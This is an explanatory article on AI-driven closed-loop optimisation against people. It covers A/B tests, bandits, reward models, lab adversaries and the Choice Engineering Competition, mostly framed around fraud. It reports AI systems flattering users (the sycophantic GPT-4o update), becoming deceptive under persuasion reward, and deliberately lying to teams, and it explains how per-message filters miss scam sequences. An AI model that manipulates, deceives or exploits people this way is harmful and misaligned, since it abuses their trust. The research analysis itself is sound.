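# Closed-loop optimisation against human targets as a form of AI misuse

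## What closed-loop optimisation against people means

Closed-loop optimisation against human targets is a form of AI misuse in which a system contacts people, measures how they respond and uses the measurement to choose its next action. The targets are the people whose beliefs or behaviour an operator wants to change, typically at their expense. The phrase is a description, not an established term, although something close to it appears now and then. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025), which presents an AI debater, lists "closed-loop optimization of conversion objectives" among the possible abuses of the technology. (A conversion, in marketing, is a purchase, a sign-up or whatever else the seller was after.)

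Suppose a fraudster invents a flood-relief charity and wants donations. The easiest method is a mass mailing, where a language model writes one appeal and the fraudster sends the same text to ten thousand addresses. With more effort, the fraudster can have a model answer whoever writes back. If one person asks for proof that the charity exists, the model supplies a plausible registration number. If another says that money is tight, the model asks for five pounds instead of fifty. Or the fraudster can send each of four appeals to a thousand people, count the payments, drop the three weakest appeals and have the model write variants of the best one for the next four thousand people.

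The mass mailing is an open loop, because nothing the recipients do affects what the fraudster sends. Producing its text is one-shot generation, because the message is generated once and its result is not used later. Answering replies and revising between batches are closed loops. Engineers make the same distinction between a boiler on a timer, which burns for an hour however warm the house is, and a boiler on a thermostat. Even if the fraudster researched every address, tailored each appeal to its reader and scheduled a reminder for day three, the loop would stay open as long as no response altered the plan. Personalisation is therefore distinct from feedback, though many systems use both.

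Any closed loop has four parts:

- **Variation:** the system has more than one thing it could do.
- **Contact:** some version reaches a person.
- **Outcome signal:** the operator measures a response, such as a reply, a click, a payment or a changed opinion.
- **Update:** the measurement changes what happens next.

A fraudster who tries different appeals on people but cannot tell which appeal produced which payment has no usable signal for learning which appeals work.

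### Conversation, campaign and training loops

Loops against people differ mainly in what the update changes. In a conversation loop, it changes the next message to the same person, and the only data it needs are that person's replies. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same; the model adapts because it reads the earlier messages before writing the next one. The exchange can be short. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models argue politics with British adults, and the persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The exchange can also be much longer. In a romance-baiting scam, also called pig butchering, the fraudster spends weeks or months building an emotional relationship before asking for money, according to *Love, Lies, and Language Models* by Gressel, Pankajakshan and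 colleagues (2025), who interviewed 145 insiders from the compounds where criminal syndicates run such scams.

A campaign loop uses results from earlier targets to decide what later ones receive. Its basic tool is the A/B test, a randomised comparison of two or more versions on a measured outcome. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's (2020) textbook on online experiments, recommends thousands of participants and an outcome measurable within a week or two. A bandit algorithm wastes fewer contacts by shifting them towards the better versions while the test is still running. A quick outcome is harder to get in some frauds. A phishing email gets its click within hours, but a romance-baiting scam may not get a payment for two months, so an operator comparing opening lines would have to settle for an earlier sign, such as whether the target agreed to move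 to a private messaging app.

With a closed loop, the operator doesn't have to guess well. Kohavi, Tang and Xu report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve. In 2012, a small change to how the search engine Bing displayed advertisement headlines raised revenue by 12%, or over $100 million a year in the United States alone, after the idea had sat in a backlog for more than six months. A fraudster with no insight into victims can profit from the same kind of testing.

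In a training loop, people's responses change the model or a second model that ranks its outputs. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and shifts towards actions with higher rewards. Since people cannot score every output, developers often train a reward model to predict people's scores and use its predictions instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) says the standard recipe at the time of ChatGPT's release used roughly 100,000 prompts with paired answers for the reward model alone, though the paper behind the recipe used 33,000.

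Hackenburg and colleagues built such a model for persuasion. They trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would move a person's opinion, then had a chatbot draft at least twelve replies per turn and send the one with the highest prediction. At nine minutes each, those conversations took more than 8,000 hours of people's time. The participants also stated their opinions before and after, which gave a cleaner signal than any fraudster is likely to get. A training loop is therefore slow and expensive to start, unless other models can simulate the audience. Once trained, the model can be used in every later conversation at little extra cost.

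One operation can run all three loops. It might adapt to each target in conversation, compare scripts across targets every week and retrain its model on the transcripts every few months. A swarm of AI-run accounts that pooled their results would be running at least a campaign loop.

### Rosenberg's manipulation problem

*The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023), by Louis Rosenberg of the company Unanimous AI, describes the loop around a single person in terms of control engineering. In what Rosenberg calls the AI manipulation problem, a system exerts influence on a user, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics to have more effect, and repeats. He compares this to a thermostat controlling the temperature of a house. The user takes the place of the house, and an influence objective set by a sponsor or a state replaces the temperature set by the homeowner. The thermometer becomes whatever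 picks up the user's words, tone of voice or facial expression, and an AI agent does the thermostat's job of deciding what to change.

*AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes a hypothetical loop that runs without any dialogue with the target. A person in a coffeehouse wears glasses that add virtual objects to the scene. A simulated couple, who look like real customers, appear at the next table and chat about a car they have bought. If the wearer seems more attentive when the couple mention the engine, they talk about performance. If the wearer's attention fades when they reach the sound system, they change the subject. The outcome signal is the wearer's gaze, posture and pupil size, and the wearer does not know that the conversation is meant to influence them.

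Rosenberg concedes that the four steps amount to an ordinary conversation and that human salespeople already read a customer and adjust, but he argues that AI systems will do it better. They can detect facial movements too slight for a person to notice, and they can keep a record of which arguments work on each user. The user, meanwhile, may meet the same system behind a dozen different faces and learn nothing about it. Rosenberg calls this imbalance "continuity asymmetry". These are forecasts, and neither paper measures how much the loop adds to persuasion. His point about memory applies fully to a scam run over text, but his point about perception matters little there because the operator sees only words and the time between them.

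Rosenberg's system accumulates knowledge of one person, whereas a campaign loop learns which messages work and applies that to strangers. It needs no dialogue, because each target may receive a single message and a failure to reply is still data. A campaign can also optimise for the outcome the operator wants, since payments arrive from many people. Within one conversation, payment usually comes late, and until then the system must rely on signs of interest. Rosenberg proposes that regulators ban real-time feedback loops around users for persuasive purposes, which would cover the coffeehouse example but not a fraudster who tests four charity appeals in batches.

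### Whether it deserves a category of its own

One argument for treating these loops as a separate kind of misuse is that the harm lies in the sequence, even though each output may look harmless. Gressel and colleagues ran commercial content filters over synthetic scam dialogues. Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, flagged 97.6% of the tax scams, which are full of threats and urgency, but correctly flagged none of the romance-baiting dialogues, which consist of friendly messages. This is good evidence against judging messages one at a time, but weaker evidence for a category built on feedback, because a fixed script of equally friendly messages would presumably have passed too. The argument fits the campaign loop better, because only someone who can see several batches could tell that the fraudster is testing the four charity appeals against one another.

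A feedback loop can also improve performance without a better underlying model. When Hackenburg and colleagues added their reward model to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, its average effect on opinion rose from about 6 to about 9 percentage points. This matched or exceeded the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. An assessment of the small model before the loop was added would have underestimated its effect by about a third. Commercial models that their developers had already trained extensively gained only 0.63 points on average, so the finding applies mostly to weak models.

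The argument against treating this as a new kind of misuse is that people already did it without AI, which changes only the cost and speed. Large internet companies run thousands to tens of thousands of A/B tests a year. Gressel and colleagues describe how scam compounds improved their methods before they had language models. Low-level workers follow playbooks and drop targets who reply rarely or have little money, and senior staff refine the scripts. Some compounds now refine their use of language models in a similar way, by circulating libraries of prompts that have worked. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) likewise describes fraud by AI agents, systems that carry out many steps without supervision, as faster and larger in scale than fraud by people. AI may not even save money, since insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour still cost less than access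 to a model.

Cost and speed matter. In one compound division that the same researchers mapped, 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and winning their trust. An operation that could shed most of them would be harder to raid and easier to copy. That would be a reason to worry more about fraud, but not enough by itself to call for a new category.

The most direct test of whether using people's responses makes persuasion more effective would compare closed and open loops with the same model, the same number and length of messages, and everything else equal except that only one side can use the responses. Such comparisons are rarer than they seem. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word static message, but the conversation lasted several minutes, so extra material and attention may account for part of the gap. In a campaign, the equivalent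 test would be to keep sending the original appeal to a random share of every batch and see whether the revised one is more persuasive.

Comparing human and AI operators who both receive feedback would test the claim about cost. If the AI loop gets more from each target, and not just more from each pound spent, then something besides price has changed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, separates process harm, measured by how often a model uses manipulative cues, from outcome harm, measured by changes in belief or behaviour. A loop that selects on outcomes could increase outcome harm without increasing process harm, and a study that counted only cues would miss the increase. If monitors that follow a whole sequence catch operations that checks on single outputs miss, then treating closed-loop optimisation as its own category would be useful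 in practice, even if the behaviour is old.

### Deliberate misuse and drift

A loop can also manipulate people when its owner wanted only engagement or good ratings. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes operators who use AI to manipulate from systems that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. A system can learn this wherever manipulation would raise its reward in training. The paper's example is a video recommender that maximises engagement by drawing viewers into a long series, which they keep watching because they have already spent hours on it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) adds that a system may start manipulating people in this way only after release, as it learns from user feedback, although most current cases of manipulation with generative AI still involve a person using it to produce manipulative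 content.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was a case of drift. It made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions "in ways that were not intended", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Some testers had found the model slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because A/B tests were favourable, according to the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* The case had all four parts of a loop, with ordinary user ratings as the signal.

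Misuse and drift are not always easy to tell apart. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports reinforcement learning runs in which researchers rewarded a model only for persuasion and misaligned behaviour emerged, though they never told it to misbehave. An operator could want persuasion, get deception and not look closely at how the results improved. The difference in motive still matters for safeguards. OpenAI began withdrawing its update three days after releasing it because the company did not want what the loop had produced, whereas a fraudster who finds that manipulation brings in more payments has an incentive to continue.

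## What feedback adds in theory

At its simplest, a campaign loop tries several versions of a message and keeps the one that does best. The gain depends on the number of versions, how much they truly differ in effect and how well the test can tell them apart. Plant breeders face the same problem when they choose which plants to breed from, and the formula they use also applies to messages. *Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes* traces the formula to the statistician Cochran.

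### Choosing among versions

If an operator tests k versions and keeps the apparent best, the expected gain over a version picked blindly is about

expected gain ≈ σ × √r × E[max of k standard normals]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the versions' true response rates, the rates they would show if the whole audience received them. The reliability r is the share of the variance in measured rates that comes from true differences rather than chance. For yes-or-no responses, r equals σ² / (σ² + p(1−p)/n), where p is the mean response rate and n is the number of contacts per version. The last term is the average value of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

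Suppose a genuine charity is choosing between ten appeals. On average 1% of recipients give, and the appeals' true response rates have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. If the charity tests each appeal on 5,000 people, r is 0.67 and the expected gain is 0.2 × 0.82 × 1.54, or about 0.25 points, so about 1.25% of recipients should give in response to the chosen appeal. With 500 people per appeal, r drops to 0.17 and the expected gain to about 0.13 points, compared with 0.31 points for a perfect test.

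The smaller test collects only about five gifts per appeal, so the bell curve is a rough approximation and the results would not be statistically convincing. On average, the test still leads to a better choice than picking an appeal at random. A charity whose staff can already guess the best appeal would gain less than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes they start with no knowledge of which will do best.

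The winner's measured response rate overstates its true rate, however. In the 500-person test, the top appeal would show a rate of about 1.75%, but its true rate would average only 1.13%. This overstatement is called the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) explains that a version comes first partly because it is good and partly because it was lucky, and the luck does not carry over to the next batch. The paper distinguishes the overstatement, about 0.62 points in this test, from the regret of having missed the true best version, about 0.18 points. With 5,000 people per appeal, the overstatement shrinks to 0.12 points and the regret to 0.06.

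The winner's curse can also stall a loop. If the charity compares each new appeal with the old winner's recorded 1.75%, it will reject appeals that are better than the old winner. For the same reason, reported results for a "best version" chosen from many candidates in a small test are probably too high.

### Cheap versions and scarce responses

A language model can write a hundred appeals for almost nothing, which raises k. The formula limits the benefit in two ways. The largest of a hundred draws is only about 1.6 times as high as the largest of ten, and every extra version needs people to test it on. The expected gains below assume that the charity has 50,000 contacts for the whole test and divides them equally among the versions.

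| Versions | Contacts per version | Expected gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25,000 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.21 |

Testing a hundred versions does no better than testing five. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) found a curve of the same shape for firms that can adopt only one of the ideas they test. A firm that tests too few ideas misses good ones, while one that tests too many gets results so noisy that the top scorer may owe its place to luck, a problem known as the winner's curse. Where a firm can adopt every idea that works, many small tests are better. Using data from Netflix, they calculated that the company should run several orders of magnitude more tests, each much smaller, if testing cost nothing. A charity choosing one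 letter can adopt only one idea, but if it can change the picture, the opening line and the suggested amount separately, it is closer to a firm that can adopt every idea that works.

Advertisers already face the shortage of responses. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) write that generative models have shifted the bottleneck from producing advertisements to evaluating them. Their main experiment, at Meta, compared 50 versions of one promotional email using 5.1 million recipients. Predictive models can reduce the number of versions to test, but the version Meta's model ranked first finished 43rd once recipients had opened or ignored the emails.

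Generating more candidates per round helps most when good ones are hard to reach by small improvements. *When Does Design Thinking Work?* (2026) simulates 80 rounds of testing and revising a design. On rugged problems, where small changes can have large and unpredictable effects, increasing the number of ideas per round from one to fifteen raised the final score from 89.6 to 94.0. On the paper's main test problem, the same increase raised the score only from 94.5 to 94.8. Nobody knows in general which kind of problem persuasion is, and the answer probably varies with the task.

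### Fast signals and faithful signals

Since contacts are scarce, a loop's speed depends heavily on what the operator counts as success. A common rule of thumb for the number of contacts needed per version is

n ≈ 16p(1−p)/δ²

where δ is the difference to detect and p the average of the two response rates. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The 16 is a rounding of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², from the standard calculation that Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, sets out.

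Suppose the charity wants to detect a 20% relative improvement. If it counts gifts, the rate goes from 1% to 1.2% and the test needs about 43,500 contacts per version. If it counts replies, and 20% of people reply, the rate goes from 20% to 24% and about 1,700 contacts per version are enough. With 100,000 addresses, the charity could compare one pair of appeals by gifts, or 29 pairs by replies.

These numbers are much larger than the 5,000 contacts that were enough in the earlier example because reliably detecting a difference takes more evidence than choosing the version likely to do better. *Test & Roll* (2018) shows that tests designed to maximise profit are often much smaller than tests designed for statistical significance. Large differences show up even in a small test, and choosing wrongly between two nearly equal versions costs little. An operator who cares only about income can therefore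 act on evidence that a researcher would reject, though gifts remain the slower signal for both.

Appeals that draw more replies may not bring in more gifts. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* applies a rule that animal breeders use when they select on one trait to improve another. With both gains measured in standard deviations, the gain in the second trait equals the gain in the first times the correlation between them. Suppose the ten appeals' true reply rates average 20%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the charity picks the appeal with the most replies after 500 contacts each, it can expect the giving rate to rise by 0.28 percentage points times the correlation between true reply rates and true giving rates. Picking the appeal with the most gifts would raise it by 0.13 points, so replies are the better guide if the correlation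 exceeds about 0.45. With 5,000 contacts each, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.83. If the appeals that provoke the most replies put donors off, so that the correlation is negative, selecting on replies lowers income.

Chou found this pattern in 15 A/B tests at Netflix, where the company wanted more plays but could also count clicks. Clicks were about six times more sensitive to changes in the product. In tests with fewer than about 2 million users per version, it was best to consider only clicks. At 5 million users, the best weighting was roughly equal, and at 25 million, plays received about 90% of the weight. In Chou's simulations, when the experimenter decided on the substitute measure alone, a larger sample raised the risk of adopting a change with no real benefit, because the extra data made the estimated effect on clicks more precise without making clicks a better guide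 to plays. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) likewise reports that substitute measures that respond faster tend to track the long-term goal less well.

A real charity's campaign shows how this can mislead. Adena and Hager (2024), in *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?*, showed Facebook users in randomly chosen German postal codes one of two videos for Save the Children and tracked donations by postal code through every channel. The video designed to arouse empathy drew about 7,200 clicks per million showings, and the one about the charity's effectiveness drew 6,600. During the two-week campaign, the empathy video also seemed to raise more money, about €27 per million inhabitants a day against €4. Over the campaign and the following five weeks together, the order reversed, with €15 for the empathy video and €21 for the other. A manager who went by clicks would have confidently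 picked the empathy video, although the differences in donations were too uncertain to prove either video better.

Optimising for a slow outcome takes more time as well as more contacts. *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* explains that breeders divide the gain from a round of selection by the length of the round, so a shorter cycle can make up for a less accurate choice. A charity could complete about fifty rounds a year using replies that arrive within a week, but only six if it had to wait two months for gifts.

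In ordinary product testing, the early effect of a change usually has the same direction as its long-term effect. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected the views of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, most of whom thought effects rarely change sign over time. They cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) argues that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, being able to run more short tests is worth more than the added reliability of longer ones.

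The exceptions tend to be changes that get a quick response but reduce goodwill. Sigerson and colleagues mention games that keep pressing players to spend until the players leave. Facebook switched off some of its filters against clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users, and the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. Pushy charity appeals may well work the same way. If so, a charity that counted only the first week's gifts would keep choosing them. An operator who never needs the same person twice would have less reason to care about lost goodwill.

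### Bandit algorithms and regret

An A/B test with equal groups sends the weaker version to half the people until the test ends. Bandit algorithms reduce this waste. They are named after slot machines, each with its own unknown payout. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes the task as a balance between staying with the option that has worked best so far and exploring others that might work better.

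A rule of always sending the version with the best record so far can fail badly. Suppose one appeal has a true response rate of 1.25% and another 1%. There is a 28% chance that the better appeal gets no gifts from its first hundred recipients. If the other appeal has received a gift by then, the rule never sends the better one again. Simple bandit algorithms avoid this by sending a randomly chosen version to a small share of contacts. Others give a bonus to versions with little data, because they might turn out well. Thompson sampling, a popular method, picks each version with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the data so far.

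The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected number of responses lost by not having sent the best version from the start:

regret after T contacts = T × μ* − [μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(T)]

Here μ* is the true response rate of the best version, and μ(t) is the true response rate of the version sent to contact t. If the charity splits 10,000 contacts equally between its two appeals, the regret is 5,000 × 0.25%, or 12.5 gifts. A system that never learned would keep losing gifts at the same rate.

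Good algorithms slow this growth but cannot stop it. For a fixed set of versions, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of contacts, according to *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014). If the versions may perform so similarly that they are hard to tell apart, the best guarantee possible is that regret grows with the square root of the product of the number of versions and the number of contacts, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains. Quadrupling the audience therefore halves the bound an operator can guarantee on regret per contact, while quadrupling the number of versions doubles it.

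Compared with a plain test, bandits mainly reduce regret, meaning the responses lost by sending weaker messages while learning which is best. Lee and colleagues simulated a test of 40 emails on 100,000 people, using the open rates from their field experiment. Thompson sampling and an equal split both chose an email that beat the best human-written one, but Thompson sampling had about 65% less regret. *Test & Roll* finds that a fixed test of the right size, followed by sending the winner to everyone else, has nearly as little regret as Thompson sampling. So most of the benefit comes from using the responses at all, and an operator can get much of it with a spreadsheet.

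### Early concessions that pay off later

Standard bandit algorithms treat each message as independent of the others, but in many exchanges an early message affects how the person responds to later ones. Suppose a charity that asks strangers for £50 gets it from 2% of them, or £1 per person contacted. If it first offers a free newsletter instead, it earns nothing at first, but 10% subscribe and 30% of the subscribers later give £50, which comes to £1.50 per person contacted. An algorithm that scored each message by the money it brought in immediately would always ask for the donation first.

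This is a sequential decision problem, in which each action changes the situation for the next. Reinforcement learning handles it by giving each situation a value. A new subscriber is worth £15 to the charity on average, so the newsletter offer is credited with that amount for each subscriber it brings in. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, leaves reinforcement learning aside as a much more general problem. Sigerson and colleagues describe a sequential problem at Facebook, which began sending users only the notifications it judged relevant. Users spent less time on the site at first, but after a year they spent more than the comparison group.

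In theory, feedback should help more in long conversations than in single messages, but learning from it there is also hard. Four possible replies at each of five turns make 1,024 sequences, and each person can go through only one. If that person sends a gift at the end, the system cannot tell which turn earned it. The system must therefore either use what it learned from earlier people or rely on intermediate signs such as a friendly answer, which brings back the problem of unfaithful signals.

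### Different people and changing audiences

The selection formula finds the version that works best on average, which may suit some people in a mixed audience badly. Adena and Hager estimated that the Save the Children campaign raised donations by about €64 per million inhabitants a day in postal codes with above-median donor potential and lowered them by €32 in the rest. A contextual bandit learns which version suits which kind of person from whatever it can observe about them, but this requires more data. If two groups have nothing in common, each needs its own comparison on gifts, with about 43,500 contacts per version.

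A conversation loop can adapt to individuals without testing versions on thousands of people, provided the best answer to each doubt is already known. For example, half of a charity's readers might doubt that it spends money well, while the other half think a small gift makes no difference. If an answer to the reader's own doubt persuades 2% to give and an answer to the other doubt persuades 0.5%, a fixed letter that addresses one doubt persuades 1.25% on average. If the charity first asks readers what their doubt is, and they answer truthfully, it persuades 2%. However, a longer letter that addressed both doubts might do nearly as well without feedback, so the advantage of feedback depends on how many different doubts there are and whether readers would tolerate the length.

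Audiences also change during a campaign. Sigerson and colleagues report that a new badge at Pinterest, a social media site, raised daily use by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later, as the novelty wore off. People can also learn to ignore advertisements, which researchers call ad blindness. Google found that these learned effects were still growing after many weeks, and at the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could more than double between two months and a year. A bandit that has settled on one option must therefore keep testing others, because the audience has changed since its early data were collected.

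Later rounds tend to bring smaller gains, even with a stable audience. Sudijono and colleagues assume that in a mature testing programme, where the company has already made the easy improvements, the average new idea has no benefit or does slight harm. The remaining ideas may also differ less from one another, and a smaller σ both leaves less to gain and makes the test less reliable. If the spread among the charity's ten appeals halves to 0.1 points and nothing else changes, the expected gain with 5,000 contacts per appeal falls from 0.25 points to 0.09.

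## Laboratory tests of steering people's choices

In theory, feedback should help most when a system acts on the same person many times and each action affects the next. Researchers have tested this with simple computer games in which a program tries to steer the player towards a particular choice or mistake. Players win a cent at a time, so the games are very different from fraud, but they let researchers compare a program that reacts to the player with one that follows a fixed plan under identical rules.

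### An adversary trained on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs to steer people's choices in three games. For each game, they used records of people playing without steering to train a small neural network to predict a player's next move from the moves and rewards so far. They then froze this imitation player and used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, to steer it. They tested the adversary on real people only after this training, because training it on people from the start would have taken far too long. In the first game, the adversary trained for up to 900,000 iterations, while the imitation player needed records of only 484 people.

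In that game, the player chooses between two squares 100 times and earns a cent whenever a smiley face appears. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether each square will pay. It must place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the session, so it can't simply pay people every time they choose the square it is steering them towards. The loop is closed because the imitation player updates its prediction of the person's next choice after every choice, and the adversary uses that prediction to place the next rewards.

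The 157 people who played against the adversary chose the favoured square 70% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues then ran the adversary against the imitation player and found that it worked mainly through timing. It put rewards on the favoured square when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one. The rewards on the other square counted towards the 25, but hardly anyone collected them. The adversary often opened with a run of rewards on the favoured square and then gave them only now and then, which saved rewards for later and barely reduced how often the player chose that square. If the player strayed, it gave rewards more often for a while. The 70% result shows that the steering worked better than an even split, but without a comparison to a good fixed schedule, it doesn't show how much the feedback contributed.

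In the second game, the adversary worked in an open loop, meaning that it received no information about the person playing. It planned the order of trials using the responses of 770 earlier players. Over 350 trials, players had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape, such as an orange circle, and hold back when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare shape appeared in 10% of the trials, and the adversary could choose only which trials those were. It put more of them towards the end, when players were more likely to press by mistake, but spread them out because a cluster would probably have made players more alert. The 139 people who faced this order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for a random order.

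An extra 2.2 errors in 350 trials is a small effect, but it shows that a plan can exploit people's shared weaknesses without any feedback from them. The difference between this result and the 70% in the first game does not measure the value of feedback, because the games count different things and neither tested both kinds of adversary on people.

The third game most closely resembles fraud. In each of ten rounds, the player receives 20 units, worth a cent each, and can invest any number of them with a trustee. The experimenter triples the investment, and the trustee decides how much to send back. Dezfouli and colleagues first had 232 people play with a trustee that repaid at random, and found that people generally invested more after a generous repayment. They then trained one adversary to play the trustee and earn as much as possible, and tested it on 209 people.

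This adversary repaid generously at first and then cut its repayments sharply, sending back nothing in the last round. It also adjusted to the player. If someone invested only 4 units in an early round, which became 12, it might return 9 to encourage a larger investment next time. It earned significantly more than the random trustee. It found this strategy by looking for the highest total over ten rounds, without being programmed to build trust and then exploit it. A second adversary, trained to make both sides' earnings equal, left a smaller gap between them, so the same method can serve a fair aim. The experiment did not include a trustee with a fixed plan, such as five generous rounds followed by five stingy ones, which might have earned nearly as much.

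### When the model of people is wrong

An adversary of this kind depends on its model to interpret the feedback. If the model is wrong, the adversary can react badly even to accurate information about the player. For example, some players try the other square once, get nothing and go straight back, and the adversary learned to place a reward there just as they left. A player who usually tries a square twice before giving up would collect that reward and learn that the other square gives rewards.

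Researchers have measured this loss in simulations of the two-option game by testing schedules on choosers they were not designed for. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) used two rival models of how people choose. In Q-learning, a standard model, the chooser keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. The other model, CATIE, combines several tendencies, including following trends and repeating the last choice. Dezfouli and colleagues swapped an adversary trained against Q-learning with the one trained on human data. The table shows the share of choices that went to the favoured option.

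| Simulated chooser | Schedule designed for | Fixed schedule | Adaptive schedule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 64% | 70% | Dan and Loewenstein |
| Q-learning | CATIE | 53% | 52% | Dan and Loewenstein |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | not tested | 73.4% | Dezfouli and colleagues |
| Q-learning | Human data | not tested | 55.2% | Dezfouli and colleagues |
| Model of human players | Human data | not tested | 76.4% | Dezfouli and colleagues |
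| Model of human players | Q-learning | not tested | 58.1% | Dezfouli and colleagues |

Feedback added six points when the model was right and nothing when it was wrong. An optimal adaptive schedule with an accurate model can never do worse than a fixed one, because it could ignore the player and copy the fixed schedule. With the wrong model, both schedules did slightly worse than simply putting all the favoured option's rewards first and the other option's last, which reached 55%. The mismatched adversaries of Dezfouli and colleagues lost between two-thirds and four-fifths of their effect above 50%.

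In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. After seeing everyone's answers, team members divided influence points among themselves and the assistant, and the team scored the points given to whoever had answered correctly. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was honest and 75% accurate. In the last fifteen, it tried to lower the team's score by choosing when to lie. When it lied, it gave the same wrong answer as the member who had been most accurate so far, which made the lie more believable.

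Some teams faced an assistant that used a simple psychological formula, in which trust rises with each correct answer and falls with each mistake. Others faced one that used a neural network trained on earlier teams' behaviour. Both assistants took account of the team's record in every round. Only the one with the neural network lowered scores by a statistically significant amount, and it lowered them significantly more than the other did. The better model may not explain the whole difference, because the assistants also differed in how far ahead they planned and how they scored success, and each group had only 12 or 13 teams.

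How a system uses feedback can also matter more than whether it has any. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method of training on imitation players to a helpful aim. Its agent divided a common pool among four players, who could keep what they received or return some to help the pool grow. One hand-written rule gave each player a share in proportion to what they had last returned. This rule responded to every player's behaviour, but a player who received little could return little, and so received even less. The trained agent cut players off often but only briefly, and its groups earned about 150% more than groups under the best hand-written rule. The imitation players had behaved almost exactly like the real ones, which helps explain why the training carried over to real players.

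A wrong model may not protect people for long, however. The adversaries in the table stopped learning when their training ended, but an operator who checked the results and saw the steering failing could retrain the model on the new players' choices. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest such a cycle for designing experiments, and conjecture that it would often converge on the desired behaviour. A campaign or training loop could therefore repair the model that a conversation loop relies on. An adversary also pushes people into situations that were rare in the original data, where the model's predictions are likely to be poor, and retraining would help with this too.

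### The Choice Engineering Competition

The best comparison of fixed and adaptive steering on people comes from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein announced in 2019. Academic teams submitted reward schedules for the two-option game, in which players made 100 choices and each option had 25 one-cent rewards. In one track, teams wrote the whole sequence in advance. In the other, they submitted a program that could use the player's past choices and rewards to place the next rewards. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people and sent more players to the entries that were doing better, much as a bandit algorithm does.

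Two versions of an adaptive program called RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick", came first and second. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that players chose the favoured option 70.4% of the time under one version and 69.2% under the other, or 69.8% across both. The confidence intervals for their leads over the best fixed schedule were 3 to 8 and 2 to 7 percentage points, which puts that schedule at about 65%. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by the program's designers, reports that their own best fixed schedule reached about 64% and was statistically indistinguishable from the winner of the fixed track.

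The best fixed schedule achieved about 15 of the 20 points that RaCaS gained over an even split, so at most a quarter of the effect, or about five points, came from reacting to the player. This is close to the six points in Dan and Loewenstein's simulation. The result is unlikely to be luck, since two nearly identical programs got nearly identical scores from different players. The comparison covers only adaptation to one player during a session. The fixed schedules had also benefited from feedback, because the organisers released data from 400 people before the competition so that teams could tune their designs.

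RaCaS is based on its designers' guess that players might value a pattern for its own sake, rather than on a mathematical model of the chooser. The designers made this guess after trying out fixed schedules on colleagues, who kept saying they had worked out the logic. RaCaS at first rewards every second click on the favoured option, then every third, fourth and fifth, before rewarding clicks more often again. If the player tries the other option, the pattern stops until the player commits to the favoured option again. After ten clicks in a row without a reward, the program makes the pattern easier.

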